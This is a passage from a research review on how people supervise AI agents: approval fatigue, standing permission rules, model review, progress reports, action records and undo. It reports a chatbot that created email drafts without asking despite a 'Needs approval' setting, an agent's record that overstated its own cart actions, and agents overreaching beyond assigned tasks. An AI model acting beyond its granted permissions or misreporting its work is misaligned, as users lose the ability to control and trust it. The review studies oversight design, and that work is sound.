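Habituation is only one reason people dismiss warnings. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) notes that other researchers blame misunderstandings of the warning or of the system behind it. Clearer wording can correct a misunderstanding, but it won't help people who are so used to warnings that they no longer read them.

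Current agents can ask for approval so often that people may stop reading the requests. Wang, Li and Tian write that a single coding task can trigger dozens of them. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that required permission, with no way to approve any in advance. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

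Many users admit they don't read approval requests carefully. Of the 107 practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them, and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people read requests carefully, and 13 had used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. Using "Always Allow" this way is worse than approving a single request without reading it, because it also removes later requests.

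An attacker could exploit approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability of their agents. It also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that wear users down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

A fall in attention is harder to show in real work, because an agent may deserve more trust as people gain experience with it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall share of approvals rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. The number of comments per review fell by 22 percent between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approvals of code written by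 people fell during the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments. But reviewers often comment to ask for changes, and better code needs fewer changes, so the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved and the reviewers had noticed. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code did get better.

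### What an approval rate can show

The most widely quoted evidence of approval fatigue is how often people approve requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93 percent for Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 percent. Anthropic says this suggests that many users click reflexively.

A high approval rate does not show whether people review requests carefully, because most requests are probably safe. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are unsafe. A perfect reviewer would deny those 30 and approve the other 97 percent. Someone who denied 30 requests at random would have the same approval rate but would catch only about one of the unsafe requests.

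Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they don't accept everything. But a plan gives people much more to disagree with than a single command. They may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, and the agent can then revise it. Users may deny commands less often than plans because they approve commands carelessly, or because commands rarely need to be denied.

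To measure whether people pay attention to approval requests, researchers have to know which requests are unsafe. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, denied the request.

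That is far below the 45 percent of unsafe actions that people denied with even the least informative design in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Those participants only had to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is much closer to everyday use. The actions also differed between the two studies, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

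The testers denied about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, though part of the drop could also come from differences between testers, since people who click through requests quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. Knowing how Anthropic chose the moment for each dangerous command would help to separate the two explanations, but Anthropic does not report this.

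Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers denied ordinary requests, so their d′ is unknown. If they denied 3 percent, as Claude Code's users do, their d′ would be about 0.8, well below the lowest figure in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and the company used the results to support a change to its own product. Still, a miss rate of 86 percent for clearly dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention than an approval rate of 97 percent.

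Companies can run similar tests on their own assistants. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting proposals with important errors and blocking them before they take effect. An assistant that books travel could occasionally show a flight to the wrong city, then tell the user about the test whether or not she caught the error. Each user would see too few of these tests to be scored reliably, but the results from many users would show whether a new request design works. Comparing those results with how often people deny ordinary requests would show whether they had become more discerning or just more suspicious.

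Planted errors might also keep people alert, as visible failures seemed to in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues. But planted requests take time and give users more to answer. The assistant also needs to ask less often, by following standing rules or letting an automated check handle routine actions, so that the traveller has some attention left for the email with the receipt attached.

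## Setting permissions in advance or deciding each time

An assistant can ask the user less often if some decisions are made another way. In model review, a second AI model checks each action, approves the routine ones and refers the rest to the user. The user can also write standing rules, such as one that covers every purchase.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5 percent of practitioners who use agents at work set limits in advance, for example by barring the agent from some folders or commands. But 22.4 percent refused to give blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time.

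### An experiment with an 18-action day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared these two options with asking about every action. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, from sorting morning email to finishing trip plans. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as adding travel insurance or reading the user's private messages.

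With per-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. For the 44 people with model review, a language model had judged the actions before the study. It passed 8 and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran without a permission request.

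| | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

Participants in all three groups let nearly all the required actions run. After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95 percent interval: 8.1 to 32.1). The estimated gap between standing rules and model review was 14.5 points, but was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = .068).

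The rules cut the number of requests by 40 percent but did not reliably save time. They saved an estimated 13 seconds compared with per-action approval, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. The likely reason, based on the published totals, is that setting the four rules took about 31 seconds, and people spent about 9 seconds on each remaining request, compared with 8 when they decided everything. If people used the same rules on a second day, they would save about 45 seconds.

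### Why the rules stopped so little

Most participants used the rules to postpone their decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. The group's 245 overreach actions ended as follows:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Blocked | Ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 66 | 133 |
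| Allow | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 245 | 97 | 148 |

So participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. When a request for overreach reached them, they approved it more often than people in the other groups did, and this was true of every one of the seven actions:

| Share of requests approved | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
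| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
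| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Writing the rules may have made people feel protected. Someone who has chosen "ask" could take the request as a sign that the safeguard is working, and relax. Or people may have reasoned that they would have chosen "never" if they objected to this kind of action. The experiment tested neither idea. The ratings of perceived control don't help decide between them, because people in all three groups felt highly in control and the differences were not significant. The ratings do show that people can feel similarly in control while allowing quite different amounts of overreach.

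Alternatively, the groups may have differed in who saw the requests. Everyone in the other two groups had to decide on all seven overreach actions. In the rules group, people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action saw no request for it, so the count left out the most cautious people. This probably inflates the 66.8 percent, but it can't explain the whole gap. If participants had denied all 46 overreach actions that their rules settled without a request, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54 percent, compared with 46 percent under model review and 40 percent with per-action approval. Chance could explain some of the remaining gap.

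The groups may also have differed. Yan first assigned people to the three arrangements at random, but too few ended up in the rules group, so a later round of recruitment put everyone there. As a result, 19 of the 35 people with rules were not randomly assigned. Among the 94 people from the first round, the gaps were larger (25 points from per-action approval and 19 from model review), so the late recruits didn't create the result, though only 16 of those 94 people had rules.

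This is one experiment by a single author. Participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation in which they couldn't lose any money or privacy. The three arrangements also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

Some of the overreach was also wanted. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, and most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport. Someone who approves $12 of insurance may simply want it. But some approvals contradicted the answers people had given to questions about similar actions before the simulated day. The rules group received 56 requests for a kind of action that the same person had said the assistant should never take, and approved 24 of them.

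### Rules that settle a decision

"Ask" is a sensible choice when a rule is too broad. The rule on sending information covered both replying to a dinner host, which was part of the task, and announcing the trip in public, which wasn't. Allowing all such messages would permit the announcement, while forbidding them would block the reply. "Never" rules blocked 11 required actions.

Breadth doesn't explain every "ask", however. Each participant had answered two example questions about each kind of action. When the two answers differed, people in the rules group usually chose "ask" (53 of 66 cases). But when both answers were "allow" or both were "never", they made that answer their rule in only 11 of 22 cases. All the private-data actions that day were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything legitimate. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for private data,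 presumably because they didn't know what they might need later.

Narrower rules could make it easier to commit. Yan suggests that an assistant could notice repeated approvals of messages to one person and propose a rule for that recipient alone. It could also show people, before they choose "ask", which actions would come back to them as requests. This fits what practitioners say they want, since 56.1 percent of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues asked for finer control over permissions. The traveller's rules might look like this:

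```
Order lunch from the usual restaurant, up to $20   allow
Email the client a changed arrival time            allow
Buy anything else                                  ask
Read bank transactions                             never
```

The software then has to identify which rule applies. Yan built a prototype in which a language model uses the developer's description of each tool to classify it by its consequences. When tested with "never" rules, the prototype missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 percent but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent. The experiment with the simulated day avoided these errors because a researcher had checked the category of every action. The prototype also classifies tools rather than individual calls, so a $15 lunch and a $295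 ticket bought with the same payment tool would be classified the same way. To apply the traveller's first rule, software would have to check the amount and recipient of each payment.

Users also need a way to change their minds. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Commercial agents generally did better. One exception was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, where the researchers found no way to withdraw an old session's access to a folder except by uninstalling the app or using the operating system's settings.

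### What model review returns to the user

The reviewer in the simulated day referred every case of overreach to the participant, but a real reviewer would miss some. Anthropic tested the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode on two sets of real actions. The model blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

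If the reviewer in the simulated day had also missed 17 percent, and people had still denied 53.9 percent of the overreach it referred to them, the group would have blocked about 45 percent of overreach. Its lead over standing rules would have been about 5 points instead of 14.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it instead sends the refusal back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. The user finds out only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This matters because users can't mistakenly approve overreach they aren't asked about, and participants in the simulated day approved 46 percent of the overreach that the reviewer referred to them. However, the user may not learn that the agent has changed its approach. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode when the stakes are high, but describes it as an improvement for people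 who would otherwise turn off approval altogether.

People who choose to be asked may also get model review without knowing it. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval". On at least three occasions in June and July 2026, it created a draft without asking, and when questioned, it said it had inferred permission from the user's request. The only way they found to prevent this in the settings was to cut off the tool entirely. An unsent draft does little harm, but users who choose "Needs approval" will reasonably expect to be asked, and may stop watching for changes made without asking them.

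### Learning from past decisions

An assistant could also work out a user's rules from their earlier choices, so the user wouldn't have to write them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this for data sharing in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people whether a future assistant should share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel-booking service. People could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for that occasion and have the assistant ask again next time.

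The system predicts a person's answer by giving a language model their earlier decisions, details such as their age group and attitude to privacy, and predictions based on people who made similar choices. The table shows how the system's errors changed as it received decisions from more of a person's earlier tasks.

| Earlier tasks | Correct predictions | Wrongly granted, of requests the person would deny | Wrongly refused, of requests the person would allow |
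|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2 to 8 | 82.1% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Using history from the first few tasks raised the system's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, mainly by preventing wrong refusals. Without any history, its accuracy was below 69 percent, the share of requests people had allowed in this test. A system that allowed every request would therefore have been more accurate than the one without history, but it would also have shared everything people wanted to withhold.

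The test included only "always" and "never" answers, which on average made up less than half of people's choices. In the other cases, people wanted the assistant to ask them again, so there was no standing preference to predict. As with the rules in the simulated day, many people apparently hadn't made a decision that software could apply for them.

At the highest accuracy, 1,000 requests like those in the test would produce about 47 wrong grants and 103 wrong refusals. A wrong refusal is usually visible and easy to fix. If the assistant withholds the traveller's passport number, the booking stops and she can supply it. But if it gives the number to a website that didn't need it, she can't take it back and may never find out. A system should therefore need more certainty to grant a request than to refuse it.

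The system could also act only when it is confident and ask about everything else. With a strict threshold, it was right 94.4 percent of the time, but it covered only a quarter of requests and left the rest to the user. If a five-second question costs the traveller 4 cents, as estimated earlier, acting on such a prediction is worthwhile only when a mistake costs less than about 75 cents on average. A mistake about her taste in music might cost that little, but one about her passport number would not. This calculation also assumes that she would answer every question correctly.

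Accuracy also varied between people. The system correctly predicted every decision for 12.7 percent of them, but only 49 percent of decisions for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. Decisions about payment details were among the hardest to predict, with 59.1 percent accuracy. In most of those errors, the system refused to share details that people would have allowed it to share.

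Giving a model a few sentences about a person's preferences seems to help it less than giving it a record of their decisions, although the studies used different tasks. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, asked 307 people to write a short statement about privacy and then decide on permissions for smartphone apps. When a model received a person's statement, its agreement with their decisions rose only from 66.5 to 70.4 percent. Agreement rose by as much as 55 percentage points for some people and fell by as much as 33 for others.

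Matching a person's past decisions may not be the right goal. Groschupp and colleagues later showed participants 611 cases in which the personalized model's decision about allowing access had differed from theirs. After reading the model's explanations, participants agreed with its decision in 48.6 percent of cases and disagreed in 42.1 percent. They were much more likely to accept the model's decision when it was stricter than their own. The explanations may have persuaded some people who had been right the first time, but at least some of the original choices were probably careless.

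If an assistant learns from careless approvals, it will keep acting on them. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may keep clicking "allow" because of approval fatigue or a deadline, so repeated approvals don't necessarily show what they want. In the simulated day, 15 of the 23 people with an "ask" rule for private data let the assistant read their bank transactions. If an assistant treated those approvals as a lasting preference, it would stop asking and so get no further decisions that could correct its mistake.

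*Hedwig* (2026), a prototype coding agent that learns from a developer's decisions, addresses part of this problem. Before saving a rule, it asks the developer to confirm its interpretation. The developer can also withdraw trust from one topic, regardless of earlier approvals. The agent scores each action. It runs those above 0.90 silently, runs those between 0.20 and 0.90 but flags them for inspection afterwards, and asks before running those below 0.20.

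The wide middle band suits code, because a developer can usually restore an earlier version, but it would not suit a purchase or an email. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of dividing permission decisions between users and software, with simulated users, and found that none worked best in every situation. An assistant that handles both code and travel may therefore need different thresholds for each.

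## Watching, interrupting and undoing

When an assistant is allowed to act without asking, its user can still watch it work, stop it, take over or reverse what it has done. All of these depend on the user noticing that something is wrong, either from progress reports while the task runs or from the assistant's record of its actions afterwards.

### Progress reports

*What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) compared progress reports from a voice assistant with silence in a mock-up of a car. The 45 participants, all from one car company, read requests aloud to the assistant. In the longer of two tasks, it had to find someone's address in an email, plan a route there, and add a charging stop if the battery would fall below 10 percent.

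One version of the assistant gave a spoken and written update about every five seconds, for example that it had found the address or was checking the battery. The other displayed "I am planning..." and stayed silent for 18 seconds in the shorter task and 33 in the longer one, then gave all the information in a single answer. Both versions finished the shorter task in 26 seconds and the longer one in 45. Every participant tried both versions, with and without a simulated driving task that required them to stay in lane.

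The table gives the effect of the reports as the average change in a person's rating divided by the standard deviation of those changes. The last column is a rough translation of this figure that assumes the changes follow a bell curve.

| Rating | Effect of progress reports | Share of people whose rating moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed | +1.01 | 84% |
| User experience | +0.54 | 71% |
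| Trust | +0.38 | 65% |
| Workload | −0.26 | 60% |

Kirmayr and colleagues had expected the reports to increase workload, since people had more messages to follow. It fell instead, perhaps because the silent version delivered everything at once, or because people find it frustrating to wait without knowing whether the assistant has understood them. The experiment had no version that only said "working on it" from time to time, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the content of the reports.

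The study also doesn't show whether the reports help people catch mistakes. The assistant followed a script and made no mistakes, so the extra trust was not a response to better performance. In principle, a traveller who hears "I've found a flight on the 21st" could stop the assistant before it books the wrong day, but only if she is listening and the assistant leaves her enough time to react.

In interviews after a session of about an hour, participants said they would want detailed reports at first and fewer once the assistant had proved reliable. They said they would still want detailed reports for requests that were new, ambiguous or important. Nobody used the assistant long enough to test these predictions.

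### Finding mistakes in the record

Progress reports are little use to someone who has stepped away. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, eight of the 12 participants wanted to do something else while the assistant worked and review the result later. Magentic-UI kept a record for later review, with a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

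Many mistakes got through anyway. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the person and assistant together got 1 of 9 attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 when collecting recipes, and 10 of 12 when working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets.

The assistant's most common mistake in the aquarium task was estimating the price for a child when it could not find it. This happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The assistant also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the assistant raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

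The record was wrong in the failed pizza order. It listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A record that an assistant writes about its own work can repeat the assistant's mistakes, so screenshots and the actual cart are better evidence than the assistant's description.

Nine participants complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to follow. One noticed that the assistant was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. The ten failures can't be attributed entirely to poor review, though, since the researchers didn't measure how often the assistant would have failed alone. The task was also less clear than it looked, because ticket prices varied by day and the three people who noticed wanted to handle this differently.

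A shorter record can hide mistakes. The comparison of three summaries described earlier had 12 participants, eight of them from the first study. They identified 39 percent of wrong answers with the flowchart of the assistant's process and 65 percent with the list of requirements, though this difference is only a rough guide because the tasks varied between designs. Six participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, but an assistant can visit all the right websites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong price from one of them.

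The redesigned record therefore started from what the user had asked for. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and listed the assumptions the assistant had made, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the original record for four and the redesigned one for the other four. The counts in this table follow from the published averages:

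| | Original record | Redesigned record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The redesign didn't help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms, which could easily be chance. People identified wrong answers about 40 seconds faster, but they were more confident about the ones they missed. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements added to this confidence. The researchers prepared the marks by hand from the assistant's own account, so a requirement that the assistant wrongly reported as met also got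 a green mark.

The study had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the two records. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

The list of assumptions may be the most useful part of the design because it covers choices that a list of actions leaves out. For the Charlotte trip, it could include "No checked bag" and "Hotel within a mile of the client's office". Three participants wanted to change an assumption in the list and have the assistant redo the work to match.

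### Stopping the assistant and taking over

Magentic-UI also lets people take control of the browser while the assistant is working. Some participants valued being able to do this, for example to follow up something interesting they had not planned to look at. But as Zhou and colleagues found with other agents, the option helps little if people don't know when to check on the assistant.

People who come back to a task later may also want to correct an error without taking over or starting again. Four participants wanted to return to the step where the error occurred, change it, and let the assistant continue from there. Four also wanted to answer an approval request with an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting the action.

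Returning to an earlier step is easy if the assistant has only run searches since then, but harder if it has already acted on the error. Suppose the assistant picks the wrong date, then reserves a hotel and emails the client before the traveller notices. Changing the date and continuing would get her the right flight, but she would still have an extra hotel reservation and a client who expects her on the wrong day. Before continuing, the assistant should list what it has already done outside its own workspace. The list would also help her if she decided to take over herself.

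In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) observed 31 people thinking aloud as they used two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The tasks were meant to be simple, and participants generally completed them and were impressed, but the researchers still identified five barriers to using the agents well. The table illustrates these barriers with examples from the Charlotte trip, not from the study.

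| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| People's expectations don't match what the agent can do | The traveller doesn't know whether it can log in to the airline's website |
| The agent presumes trust it has not earned | It wants her card details before it has shown her a suitable flight |
| It doesn't adapt to different ways of working together | She wants to choose the hotel herself, but it presents a finished booking |
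| It communicates too much | A warning about the date is buried among descriptions of clicks |
| It doesn't recognize its own limits | It keeps retrying a page it cannot operate instead of asking her to take over |

Unlike the people who complained about too much communication, people in the in-car study preferred more of it. Their assistant gave only a few short updates in less than a minute, and Kirmayr and colleagues had settled the level of detail beforehand with the help of seven experts. A browser agent that describes every click for 20 minutes communicates far more. People apparently like to hear about results and decisions, such as a charging stop that adds six minutes, more than about each action that led to them.

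### Acting with an undo button

In *When Interfaces “Act for You”*, Balaskas, Komis and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an assistant acts and lets them reverse the action. Their 72 participants did three short shopping tasks in a mock online shop while a camera tracked their eyes. In some tasks, the assistant only recommended a product, a coupon or a delivery option, and the participant did the clicking. In others, it filled the cart, applied the coupon and chose the delivery itself, and the participant could undo or edit its choices. The tasks ended before payment.

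About half the participants saw only short statements of what the assistant recommended or did. The others also saw a preview of its actions and a brief reason, such as a product's price or rating.

For people who saw only the short statements, tasks took about three minutes when the assistant only recommended and 26 seconds less when it acted. But when it acted, they trusted it 0.35 points less on a 5-point scale, felt 0.61 points less in control, and were 0.75 points more uneasy about delegating. The undo button evidently didn't make up for the loss of control. Its exact effect is unknown because every version that acted had one.

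The preview and reason reversed the loss of trust. Adding the published coefficients puts trust about 0.6 points higher when the assistant acted than when it recommended, and perceived control about the same in both cases. Unease also fell but remained higher when the assistant acted. People may understand what an assistant is doing and still dislike having it act for them.

The odds that a participant would override at least one of the assistant's choices were about three times as high when it acted as when it made recommendations (95 percent interval 1.3 to 6.9). If participants overrode a choice in 10 percent of the tasks with recommendations, for example, they would do so in about 25 percent of the tasks where the assistant acted. Some of the increase may come from the researchers counting reversals, such as removing a product from the cart, as overrides. Participants could ignore a recommendation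 they disliked but had to reverse an action, so the same disagreement was more likely to count as an override when the assistant acted.

The preview and reason did not clearly change how often people overrode the assistant, but they did change where people looked. With them, participants spent a larger share of time looking at the chat, especially when the assistant acted. After an action, they looked at the updated cart or its controls about a third of a second sooner. They also looked back and forth between the chat and the controls less often when the assistant acted. Balaskas and colleagues interpret this as more efficient checking, but people may also have checked less because the explanation reassured them.

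Distinguishing these explanations would have required an assistant that made some mistakes on purpose, which Balaskas and colleagues suggest for future research. The experiment shows that a short explanation can raise trust, but not whether the assistant deserved that trust. The article also contains at least one error, an average of 5.176 for perceived transparency on a scale that ends at 5. The direction of the results is plausible, but the exact figures call for some caution.

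### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs to compare new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20 percent of sessions with full auto-approve, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The auto-approve figures are percentages of sessions, not turns.

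Anthropic attributes the two trends to a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves each action can deny a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. With auto-approve, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent, so a person who switches to it will interrupt more often even if they are only as careful as before.

A rough calculation can test whether this switch is enough to explain the numbers. Let *a* be the share of turns that people interrupt when they approve each action, and *b* the share they interrupt with auto-approve. If these rates don't change with experience, and both kinds of session have equally many turns, then:

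```
new users:           0.8 × a + 0.2 × b = 5%
experienced users:   0.6 × a + 0.4 × b = 9%     →   a = 1%,  b = 21%
```

People would have to interrupt about 20 times as often with auto-approve as without it. That is possible, but the gap is very large, and the published figures don't give the two rates separately. It seems more likely that something else also raised the number of interruptions.

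### Harder tasks, longer turns and users who leave

Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. As tasks became more complex, people interrupted more often and Claude Code stopped more often to ask for clarification. Later data fits this explanation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimates that the value of the average session rose by 27 percent. However, this figure compares earlier with later months, not new users with experienced ones, and is based on a coarse estimate of what the work would have cost on a freelance marketplace.

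Turns may also have become longer. In the same data, a prompt from someone who seemed to be a novice at the task led to about 5 actions by the agent, and a prompt from an expert led to about 12. If people are equally likely to interrupt at every action, the interruption rate would rise from 5 to 9 percent if turns had about 1.8 times as many actions, which is a smaller difference than the one between novices and experts. This is only suggestive, because knowing a subject well isn't the same as having used Claude Code for a long time, but interruptions per turn could rise without anyone watching more closely. Interruptions per action, or per minute of work, would be a better measure of attention.

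The people who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The auto-approve comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five or more a day. Many less enthusiastic users had presumably left or were using the agent too little to get that far.

In theory, users leaving could explain the whole rise in auto-approve. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users always use it, the other 80 never do, and nobody changes their habits. If 50 of those 80 leave and nobody else does, the share using auto-approve rises to 40 percent. Such one-sided departures are unlikely, but a milder version could account for part of the increase.

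Departures could raise the interruption rate too, if people who give up easily leave and those who correct the agent stay. The later data offers some indirect support. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic classified 19 percent of novices' sessions as abandoned, compared with 5 to 7 percent of everyone else's. But people who abandoned a session may have kept using the product, and the classification relied on a model to interpret the transcript. A more direct test would follow the same people from their first session to see whether their behaviour changed. If those who reached 750 sessions had used auto-approve 40 percent of the time from the beginning, experience would not explain that rate.

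The default setting could also explain the rise in auto-approve. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the setting, so some new users may have wanted auto-approve but not yet switched it on. This would not explain the interruptions by itself.

Nor does every interruption catch a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, a model classified the reasons as follows:

| Common reasons for interrupting Claude Code | Share |
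|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

A higher interruption rate could reflect closer supervision, more impatience, or a habit of starting with a vague request and adding details later. Even the largest category includes both the user's omissions and the agent's errors. Anthropic infers "some form of active monitoring", which is reasonable for some users, but the figures don't measure how many harmful actions people stopped or missed.

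Fewer interventions can also go with better results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models and the product were also improving, which could explain both changes.

Newer figures on auto-approve are hard to compare with these. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, but that figure combines new and experienced users. That month, it also made model review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. More people will therefore let the agent work without approving each action, whether or not they have learned to trust it through experience. Neither of the later publications gives interruption rates by experience, so it is unclear whether people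 who get this mode by default will also learn to watch and interrupt.

### When undo can replace approval

If an action is easy to reverse, an assistant can often act first and let the user undo it. This saves the user a request each time, but she has to notice the unwanted action before it does harm. Let *e* be the share of actions that are unwanted and *L* the loss if one goes uncorrected. Asking costs *c* and catches a share *a* of the unwanted actions. With undo, the user notices a share *d* in time and pays *u* to reverse each one. The average cost per action is then:

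```
ask first:            c + e × (1 − a) × L
act and allow undo:   e × [d × u + (1 − d) × L]
```

Suppose that 5 percent of actions are unwanted and each costs $20 if nobody corrects it. A question costs 4 cents, as in the earlier examples, and catches 80 percent of the unwanted actions. Undoing an unwanted action takes a minute of the user's time, worth 50 cents. All these values are illustrative.

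| Action | Ask first | Act and allow undo |
|---|---|---|
| Changed file, user notices 90% of unwanted changes in time | $0.24 | $0.12 |
| Changed file, user notices 50% of unwanted changes in time | $0.24 | $0.51 |
| Sent email, user cannot undo it | $0.24 | $1.00 |

Undo is the better choice for the file only if the user usually notices the change. If the assistant corrects a figure in a long report without mentioning it, the saved old version is of little use to the user, who has no reason to look for it. The assistant should show what it changed, with the old and new text side by side and a button to restore the old one.

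The comparison also depends on how carefully people answer approval requests. If they caught only 13.6 percent of unwanted actions, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers denied dangerous commands, asking first would cost about 90 cents per action. Undo would then be better for the file even if the user noticed only half the unwanted changes. For the email, asking first would still be slightly better than sending without asking.

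An email cannot be undone once the client has read it. The traveller can send a correction, but the client will still know what the trip cost, or may already have changed an appointment. Some email services offer to "undo" a message by holding it for a few seconds before they send it, which gives her a chance to veto it. This can work when she is watching the assistant send the message, but it can't replace approval when she has left the assistant to work alone.

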